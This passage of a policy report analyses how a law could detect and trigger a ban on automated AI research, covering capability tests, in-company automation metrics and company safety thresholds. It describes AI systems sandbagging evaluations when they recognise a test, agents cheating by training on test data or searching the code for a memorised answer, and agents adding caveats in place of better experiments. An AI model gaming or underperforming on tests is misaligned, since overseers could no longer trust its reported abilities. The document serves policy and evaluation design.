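The TasteVal results are compatible with those of Owen and Bye's test. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and TasteVal tested whether it could make good small-scale choices among known methods within minutes. A system can do that better than experts and still fail to invent a technique. How much this failure matters depends on how much AI progress comes from inventions. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, a system could do most of the work without passing Owen and Bye's test.

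### Choosing directions

Anthropic's test of how well Claude chooses the next step in a research project comes closest to measuring research taste. When the researcher had taken a wrong turn, Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. When the researcher had chosen well, it was better only about 20% of the time. A fairer overall figure would weight these results by how often researchers take wrong turns. If they did so at one decision in four, Claude's suggestion would be better about 31% of the time (a quarter of 64 plus three-quarters of 20). Nobody knows the true proportion, however, and another Claude model judged the suggestions. The test also covers only the next step within a project, which is a much smaller decision than what a laboratory should study next year.

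In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement over longer periods, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own AI reviewers raised problems, the agents added caveats to the text instead of doing better experiments.

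Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that Kapoor is a well-known sceptic about rapid self-improvement. But METR found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pattern may extend beyond AI research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

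### Why a score can mislead

If a legislator had written CORE-Bench into a bill in 2024, the test would have stopped distinguishing between models before most bills could become law. Tests can also become unreliable when their answers get into training data. While Owen and Bye were finishing their report, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the paper with the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that technique from memory, and it searched the starting code for the technique's name. A statute therefore has to name the ability and let a regulator choose and replace the tests. But a developer can then argue in court that the regulator's latest test does not measure the ability named in the statute.

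Results also depend on the tools and compute that the tester supplies, as TrainExplorer's gain from better organisation showed. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% for 53% more money, though the gain could be due to chance. In the shadow evaluations, both agents left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. The cause may be poor judgement, or poor time management by the software around the model. Researchers call a test's failure to bring out an ability that the system has under-elicitation. The sample clause refers to the tools and compute available to the developer, so a test on a single chip could badly underestimate what a company with 100,000 chips can do.

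All of this could happen by accident, but a ban would give developers a reason to do it deliberately. A company close to the ban's threshold could supply poor tools, set a tight budget, or train its model to do badly on anything that looks like AI research. Refusals are the simplest method. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn were right to treat the refusals as missing data, because a system that refuses a task may still be able to do it. If a regulator counted refusals as failures, a developer could escape the ban by training its model to refuse research tasks, then train the refusals away later. A model could also underperform deliberately if it had a reason to, since frontier models can often recognise a test.

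Scores can also be too high, because agents sometimes train on the test data or select a lucky run. A developer could fairly object if its model passed the threshold by cheating. METR uses both software and people to check its runs for cheating before it publishes a result. A regulator would have to do the same and keep the records so that the developer's lawyers could examine them.

### Making the test harder to defeat

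The best way to address under-elicitation is to spend more. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123. A regulator could reasonably start by giving the agent as much money as the expert, and more if the developer spends more in its own work. It should also demand the developer's internal tools and a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. For the rest of the test, METR's routine is a useful guide. METR tries different set-ups on practice tasks, uses the best one on the real tasks, and checks that the agent did not run out of budget. This takes at least one to two weeks, which is short enough even if abilities double every few months.

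Keeping tasks private helps prevent systems from memorising the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn don't release theirs, and METR forbids companies that host open models for its tests from keeping the data. Secrecy could cause problems in court, because defendants normally get to examine the evidence against them. A judge could let the defence's experts see the tasks in confidence, and the regulator could then retire those tasks. Replacing them would not be expensive. Each TasteVal task took about 30 hours to write, and if the 24 experts made one attempt each, the human comparison cost about $220,000.

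Independent testing is harder to arrange, because the developer controls the model. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the right to redact confidential information and redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can use those disclosures to decide how far to trust METR, but a court could not convict a developer on evidence that the developer had redacted. A regulator would need a legal right to see everything and to show it to a judge in private.

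Even a generous, private and independent test can't prove that a system lacks an ability. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) addresses this problem with "limit evals", the hardest tests that someone could in principle run within about a year. A system that fails much easier tests would almost certainly fail these too, so the easier tests are enough while models are weak. Once a system passes the hardest tests, nobody has a practical way left to show that it lacks the ability, and Karnofsky argues that people should then assume there is a strong possibility that the system has it. For AI research, a limit eval might consist of 20 or 30 shadow evaluations at the scale of a real laboratory, with reviewers who don't know which papers are by people.

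Karnofsky was writing about voluntary commitments by companies, but the reasoning also supports moving the burden of proof to the developer. A drafter could add a paragraph to the sample clause:

> (6) Unless the person shows otherwise, the regulator may presume that an AI system can do a part of frontier AI research if the system matches skilled researchers on the hardest test of that part that the regulator can practicably run.

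A developer could rebut the presumption by showing that its model had memorised the answers, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have done, or that the model fails at similar work inside the company. Putting this burden on the developer is fair because it holds the training data and the work records. It is less fair in a criminal trial, where prosecutors normally have to prove every element of the offence, so the presumption would suit an order to stop training better than a prison sentence.

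The rule also has to stop a developer from avoiding the trigger by submitting its model to few tests. IDAIS's demand that developers demonstrate safety themselves would solve this, but taken literally it would require them to prove that a model lacks a capability. A workable version would require the developer to show that its model fails a stated set of tests under the regulator's conditions, after a serious attempt to make it pass.

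### What a court could conclude

A good test can prove that one version of a model, with certain tools and a certain budget, did certain tasks at least as well as the people it was compared with. Courts often use this kind of evidence to decide whether a product or a driver met a standard, and a success is hard to explain away if nobody cheated.

The defence's expert would dispute that results on those tasks show an ability to do research in general. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 lies entirely above 1, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval reflects only variation between tasks and between runs. It doesn't account for the possibility that better experts would have set a higher standard, or that eight tasks on one chip are unlike frontier research, which Jaffe and Sherburn admit.

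No test gives the [A]% in paragraph (1)(a) directly, because someone has to decide how much each part of research counts. As a first step, Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier company into six categories and more than 60 tasks, and rated how far AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are its staff's opinions, and the list does not determine how much each task should count. The invented example below applies two sets of weights to the same test results.

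| Part of research | Test result | Weight by working time | Weight by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing results | can do it | 10% | 5% |
| Engineering | can do it | 40% | 25% |
| Optimising | can do it | 20% | 15% |
| Proposing experiments | can do half | 20% | 25% |
| Choosing directions | can't do it | 10% | 30% |
| Share the system can do | | 80% | 57.5% |

If the law set A at 75, the ban would apply to this system under one set of weights and not under the other, even if everyone agreed on the test results. The legislature should therefore fix the weights, or drop the percentage from paragraph (1)(a) and list the parts of research that a system must be able to do for the ban to apply. A list is easier to prove because the prosecution would need evidence on each part, and no witness would have to defend a number that no experiment had measured.

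A test cannot show how much faster AI would improve if the developer used the system for research. That depends on the supply of chips, how severe the bottlenecks are, and how much progress additional research yields, and a high score doesn't establish any of these. If the statute makes acceleration part of the trigger, prosecutors will need evidence from inside the company.

When a system fails the tests, a court can conclude only that it had not shown the ability under those conditions by that date. Such a finding should expire quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in six months, so a developer's next model could be far more capable before even a six-month certificate expired. Better tools can also raise an unchanged model's score, so the developer should have to repeat the tests whenever it changes the tools or trains a new model.

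## Measuring how much research is automated inside a company

Paragraph (1)(b) of the sample clause applies when AI systems do a stated share of a developer's research. Tests of a model's abilities cannot establish that share, because a company may leave a strong model idle or get a lot of work from a weaker one. An inspector has to examine the company's code, staff, chips and results. AI companies now publish figures on all of these, but the figures differ so much that a company could choose one to support almost any conclusion.

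### Counting code

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Claude's share of the code that Anthropic's staff add to the shared codebase was in the low single digits until February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code. By May 2026 it was more than 80%. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its software fails to recognise some of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more because they also count scripts and experimental code. Both figures may be honest, but a law with a threshold of 85% would apply only under the leaders' figure.

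At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. These figures cover the whole company, including many programmers who don't work on AI research. Managers can also push such a figure up. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. A legal threshold would instead give managers a reason to keep the figure low, and engineers could submit an agent's code under their own names. An inspector could catch this by comparing the merged code with the agents' session logs, but would need access to both.

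Even an accurate count of AI-written code can exaggerate how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and an agent starts adding 400 more. AI's share is then 80%, although the engineer writes as much as before.

Output per engineer has a similar weakness. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, and that many of them now consider Claude's code about as good as a person's. Still, code now takes so little effort to produce that its volume means much less than it used to. GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is stored, received about one billion commits (saved changes)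 in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, though the world's software is surely not improving 14 times as fast.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had been putting the job off and would probably not have assigned someone to it for that long. Counting the fixes as four years of progress would therefore overstate their value, and repairing a service for customers is not AI research.

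### Asking staff, and checking their answers

Staff know about work that leaves no trace in the code, such as reading, planning and abandoning bad ideas. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true increase was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Others had stronger doubts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote, in the title of a response included in a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold figure were real.

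An auditor can check that a company asked a fair question and reported all the answers, but these checks don't show that the answers are right. The best-known evidence that they may be wrong comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

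The tools in that trial are long out of date, so its slowdown has little bearing on current models, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.8), when it had made them 0.84 times as fast (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their estimated fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to different people using much better tools, but the trial shows that sincere estimates can be far off.

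METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. In February, it reported that programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference. However, METR thinks that AI tools from late 2025 probably did speed programmers up, and that the trial missed much of the benefit. Programmers who rely heavily on AI have good reason to avoid a trial that may forbid it, and to withhold the tasks where it would help most. METR is redesigning the study. Its later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed relied on evidence from inside the company instead.

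Random assignment is still the most convincing way to measure uplift, and an outside body can run the trial and publish the method. But the trial delays the company's work more as AI improves. If AI makes staff four times as productive, each task randomly assigned to be done without AI takes four times as long as it would with AI. Staff may also have lost practice at working unaided, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. The company may have replaced the model by the time the results are in.

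*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. If AI alone does as well as the mixed team, the people are no longer contributing much to that kind of task. This comparison is more informative about automation than an average time saving, but it depends on how the people and the AI divide the work. It also depends on the people's skill, so researchers should report whom the AI was compared with.

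### Counting the changes that need a person

Google DeepMind measures how often its staff have to step in. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI was automating some components of the lab's research while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. These figures are compatible. If an agent writes 90 lines of a 100-line change and an engineer writes the other ten, AI has written 90% of the code, but the change still needed a person.

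OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how long a person would have needed for each task that the company's researchers gave to agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic had another Claude model judge its sessions, and counted a session as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026.

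This measure is closer than a count of lines to what paragraph (1)(b) covers, because it distinguishes an agent that works alone from one that needs constant help. But "steer" could mean anything from a one-word hint to a complete redesign. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could require an engineer to adjust every change, however good it was. The figure can also fall simply because staff are too busy to check the agent's work and correct it.

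Agents' session logs contain every instruction a person gave, so an inspector could draw a random sample of sessions and grade how much each instruction mattered. A company will want to use an AI model to do the grading, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, because there are far too many sessions for people to read. The inspector should have people grade some of the same sessions and compare the results.

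### Following the chips

If chips are the scarcest resource in AI research, whoever decides how to use them has a good deal of control over the research. At Google DeepMind, agents now choose and run some of the experiments for the next Gemini model, within computing budgets they manage themselves. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, revealed this in November. The lab has not disclosed what share of its compute the agents control.

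That share would be a better measure of research judgement than any measure of code, but it depends heavily on what else the company is doing. Suppose the final training of a new model takes 10% of a laboratory's chips and agents choose all the experiments that run on the rest, so AI directs 90% of the compute. If the company then starts a much larger final training run that takes half the chips, AI's share falls to 50%, even though agents still choose all the experiments. A regulator should therefore leave out final training runs or count them separately.

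OpenAI has published a different figure, the time its agents spend running. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Researchers who ran experiments were also each running more of them than at any time since January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its compute had also grown a lot, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers. An hour of running time also counts the same whether the agent is pursuing a good idea or a bad one.

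Companies keep detailed records of compute because idle chips waste money. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, it could calculate that those models' share of the chips used in certain training work had fallen by 59.2% in a week, and that other models had made up most of the difference. An inspector could check similar records against the software that assigns jobs to chips. It is harder to find out whether a person or an agent chose each job, since a researcher can launch an experiment that an agent designed.

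Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to compute, reasoning that a company replacing people with AI will spend relatively more on chips. An accountant could verify this from the books. But a further rise would be weak evidence of automation, because the leading companies were already spending a growing share of their budgets on compute between 2014 and 2024, when AI could do very little of their research.

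### Measuring the pace of progress

The company's overall rate of progress reflects everything the other measures miss, including bottlenecks. Google DeepMind based its other main finding in October on this measure, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The lab's internal index of capability had risen steadily. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Decrypt reported that the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

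A month later Kavukcuoglu seemed to disagree. In an interview he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Part of the conflict is over what the term means. The News International describes the approach as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is automated AI research with people still in charge. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu also considers full recursive self-improvement far away. The setting may also have mattered, since a company has reason to understate AI's role in a safety report, and the person in charge of new products has reason to emphasize it in an interview about them.

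The two statements could also both be right, because progress can hold steady even when AI is contributing to it. Suppose the easy ideas have run out, and human researchers alone would now advance at three-quarters of their former pace. If AI makes up the missing quarter, the index keeps rising at the old rate. The company can truthfully report no acceleration, even though it is progressing about 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI (1 ÷ 0.75). A progress multiplier always compares the company with a hypothetical version of itself without AI, so nobody can read it directly off a chart.

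Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much less compute a company needs each year to reach a given score. This tracks research progress more closely than raw capability does, since buying more chips won't directly improve it. However, some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, so a bigger budget can still inflate the result. The measure can also keep improving while the best achievable score stays the same. OpenAI's pretraining loss can also fall faster even if automated research contributes nothing. Outsiders can test the models a company sells, but they need its cooperation to test its internal models, which are often the most advanced.

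### Proposals for standard metrics

Companies can avoid awkward comparisons by inventing their own measures, so several groups have tried to standardise them. In 2025, Anthropic took an early step by including a staff survey in the technical documents for Claude Opus 4.5, on whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job. CSET later listed signs of automation inside companies, alongside benchmark scores, as indicators to watch.

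Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list of research tasks, modelled on the database that the American government uses to break occupations down into tasks. If every company used the same list, a regulator could compare their reports. OpenAI has used Epoch AI's list to sort what its agents write into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026 the agents wrote more in every category, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. That share may understate the agents' influence, because an agent can recommend an experiment in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to carry it out.

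The most complete proposal is that of Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy institute GovAI. They published 14 metrics in March 2026, and rated how feasible each would be to collect and how reluctant companies would be to share it. Seven of them bear directly on how much research AI does and how well people supervise it:

| What the company would report | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity |
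|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Yearly savings in compute for the same performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
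| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

Companies are likely to volunteer the staff survey at the top of the table, because it is cheap and makes their products look good. The record of high-stakes decisions at the bottom would be much more useful to an inspector, because it covers the part of research that people still mostly control. Whenever a company launched a large training run or divided compute between teams, the staff involved would record what AI had contributed, such as supplying the options or making a recommendation that they adopted without much change. A company could ask for this on the form that managers sign to approve a run. That would help to expose managers who approve whatever the AI suggests, though staff might understate its role to protect their reputations.

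Tracking how researchers spend their time is a promising middle option. Software would monitor their screens and classify their activity, so a shift from writing code to instructing agents would show up within weeks. It would miss thinking done away from a screen, and employees may reasonably object to the surveillance. The number of researchers is easier to measure but is a poor early warning. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable shortly before full automation because each can direct more AI, so companies might keep hiring more researchers until they no longer need any.

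They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Legislators could use the totals to see how quickly automation was spreading. To apply a research trigger, the regulator would also need figures for each company, to know which one had crossed the threshold.

### One company, three numbers

A company could correctly report that AI writes 80% of its code, that its staff estimate a fourfold uplift, and that its progress multiplier is 1.3, even though these numbers might seem to contradict each other.

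If an engineer still writes 100 lines of code a day while an agent adds 400, AI's share of the code is 80% and total output is five times what it was. Some of the new code is for tools that nobody really needed, so the engineer fairly estimates that useful output has risen fourfold. If a typical research project used to take 100 days, with 31 days of staff work and 69 days of waiting for experiments and training runs to finish, working four times as fast cuts the 31 days to about eight. The waiting stays the same because every other project needs the same chips. The project now takes 77 days, so it runs about 1.3 times as fast as before.

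The same code share and uplift would give a very different multiplier at a company with less waiting. The multiplier would be 1.8 if staff work had filled 60 of the 100 days, and about 3.1 if it had filled 90. The survey could also be wrong without anyone noticing, because a true uplift of only two would still give a multiplier of 1.3 if staff had worked for 46 of the 100 days. A regulator who has one of these numbers therefore can't work out the others.

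*Four views of AI automation* distinguishes such figures by whether they describe automation for the model, the researcher, the laboratory or the economy. The code share describes the model's output, uplift the researcher's, and the multiplier the laboratory's. The post also predicts that the researcher's view will disappear as AI takes over more of the decisions. For example, an uplift survey would make little sense at a laboratory with three employees and a million agents.

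For paragraph (1)(b), uplift is the most useful of the three, provided that somebody measures it instead of asking staff to guess. If people get *u* times as much research done in the same hours, their own hours account for 1/*u* of the work, and AI's share is

1 − 1/*u*

An uplift of four means AI does 75% of the work. If the staff have overestimated as badly as the programmers in METR's study did, the real uplift is 2.7 and the share is 63%. If the real uplift is two, the share is 50%. An error of that size could easily decide whether a ban applies, so the law should not rely on a survey.

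A regulator could instead draw a random sample of, say, 200 finished pieces of research each quarter. Experts would estimate how long skilled people would have needed for each piece without AI, and the company's records would show how long its staff actually spent. If the estimates came to 4,000 hours and the staff had spent 1,000, AI's share would be 75%. Experts will misjudge individual tasks, and many of those errors will cancel out in a large sample, but a general tendency to guess too high will not. The regulator could check for one by paying people to do a few of the tasks unaided. A drafter could put the method into the sample clause:

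> (7) For paragraph (1)(b), the share of research that AI systems do is 1 − *H*/*T*. *T* is the time skilled people would have needed to do a random sample of the person's frontier AI research without AI systems, and *H* is the time people spent on that sample, excluding time spent only on approving AI systems' work.

Without the exception for approval, a company could lower AI's share by hiring people just to click "approve". Restricting the sample to frontier AI research excludes jobs like Claude's 800 fixes, but not experiments that a company runs only because AI has made them cheap. The regulator should calculate the share with and without those experiments, and the law should specify which result counts.

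The code share is still worth collecting every month, since collecting it takes almost no effort and a sudden jump would help the regulator decide where to look more closely. The multiplier fits best in paragraph (5), because it is too uncertain to be the trigger. If the range of a regulator's estimate were as wide as METR's for Anthropic, a company with a true multiplier of 1.3 might look unchanged while AI did three-quarters of its research.

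Paragraph (7) gives little weight to decisions because they take little time. A researcher may need ten minutes to choose a direction that keeps agents busy for months. If AI took over that choice, its measured share of the research would hardly change. The regulator should therefore also record whether a person or an AI decided to do each piece of work in the sample.

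## Deciding where on the scale the ban begins

The sample clause still has two blanks: the share of AI research that a system must be able to do before the ban begins, and the share that AI must actually be doing. Nothing marks the day when a useful tool becomes an automated laboratory, so a drafter has to pick a point on a scale like this one:

- AI assists: people do the research and use AI for suggestions and short pieces of code.
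- AI executes: people specify a task, such as repairing a broken export button, and AI carries it out.
- AI runs projects: people set a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and AI works out how to reach it.
- AI does everything: it also decides what a team should build next quarter.

Anthropic gives these examples to show how its employees' tasks grow with experience. Its engineers used to copy snippets from a chatbot by hand, but its agents now run code for hours and delegate work to other agents. Much of the company's work therefore falls between the second and third stages.

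### The lines that companies have drawn

Three companies have published thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The policies are voluntary, and crossing a threshold leads to safeguards rather than a ban. But the companies had to choose a point on the same scale, and some have since had to decide whether they had reached it.

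| Company | Earlier lines | Current lines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: AI fully automates entry-level research; AI dramatically accelerates progress | 2026: a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost; or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI |
| OpenAI | 2023: AI does AI research fully autonomously | 2025, High: AI helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Critical: AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
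| Google DeepMind | 2025: one level for acceleration, one for full automation | 2026: AI use has substantially accelerated progress; AI can fully automate any team that improves AI, at similar cost |

Anthropic has changed its thresholds the most. Under its 2025 policy, if a model could automate entry-level research, the company had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

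Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the old version relied on if-then commitments, which required specified safeguards to be in place if a model crossed a threshold. The rewrite removed Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if it could not meet that requirement. It also separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. SaferAI, which rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, according to the course notes *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This is much weaker than a duty to pause, and a legislature can't rely on it.

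The April revision also clarified that "doubling" means twice the progress in AI's overall capabilities, not twice the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. The distinction matters because a fourfold uplift in productivity can multiply progress by only 1.3. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the current test, in which Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. The test also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration.

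In August Anthropic reported that it had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the report, Anthropic called it "plausible" that it had exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the line by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

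Anthropic then changed its position in public filings for its stock market listing. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

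Crossing the line did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company is "evaluating the implications", and its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and strengthening security. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), asking for legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

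OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels. The new version also allowed OpenAI to release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework did not specify the Critical safeguards.

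According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists tests for critical abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but only tests for the High level in self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defined a superhuman research scientist. It adds that in the earlier GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside body had evaluated.

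OpenAI's handling of a different threshold, the one for cyberattacks, shows what it does when a model reaches the top of its scale. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company's Astra model approached the Critical level and the company began rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach that level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

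Google DeepMind can use evidence of its own progress to judge whether a model has crossed one of its research lines, because it thinks no outsider is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. The April 2026 revision mostly changed other parts of the framework. It merged research automation with the risk of models pursuing the wrong aims, and added a lower level for models capable of stealth, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for models that cross a research line. It also requires other safeguards for their release and for risky internal uses, but not for further development.

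Google DeepMind's October finding of no significant acceleration puts it below its first line. But that line compares progress with historical rates, so if AI only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, the lab could automate a great deal of research without crossing it. The second line is ambiguous because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and the first could happen years before the second.

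These cases give a drafter little reason to copy a company's threshold unchanged. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a laboratory that crosses a threshold without apparent harm to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. A legislature could do the same, but would have to do it in public.

### Whether research taste is the decisive missing part

People who think the work still left to humans is the part that matters will want the ban to begin near the top of the scale. On this view, a system that lacks the taste to choose good problems is only a capable assistant, however much code it writes. Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental and depends mainly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results. Even if Claude never develops good taste, a researcher who only sets directions can steer far more work than before. Taste may also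 be an ordinary skill that models lack for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes.

Sceptics can answer that incremental progress still depends on choosing good directions. Speeding up an agent that keeps following a poor direction, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, only makes it waste computing power faster. Anthropic's experience gives this some support, since its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The company also concedes that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce good taste.

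Suppose a researcher used to start one project a month, and three in ten succeeded. With AI she starts ten a month, but has less time to think about each, and only one in ten succeeds. She runs ten times as many projects, but her successes rise from 0.3 a month to one, or about 3.3 times as many. The sceptics are right that poor choices cancel much of the gain, but the remaining gain is still large.

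Human choices also might not slow research enough to give a legislature time to act. By Amdahl's law, they would hold the multiplier below six only if they took more than a sixth of a project's time before automation. A shortage of chips seems more likely to keep it that low. Whether AI can do research entirely without people may well depend on taste, but a ban triggered only when AI acquires taste could begin long after progress had become too fast for legislators to keep up.

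### Working out the lead time

Suppose AI would take three more years to reach general superiority if people did all the research at their usual pace. A progress multiplier of 2 would cut those 36 months to 18, a multiplier of 4 to nine, and a multiplier of 10 to 3.6. If a government needs six months to act, the ban's trigger has to be set below a multiplier of 6, which would leave only six months.

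One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the developer makes 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting the threshold. The remaining 21 months' worth then takes only 4.2 months, which is less time than the government needs.

The limit of 6 rests on several generous assumptions, including that the regulator notices the crossing at once. With the quarterly samples in paragraph (7), a company could cross the line the day after a sample and go unnoticed for three months, and grading the next sample might take another month. That delay would raise the notice the government needs to ten months and lower the highest safe multiplier to 3.6.

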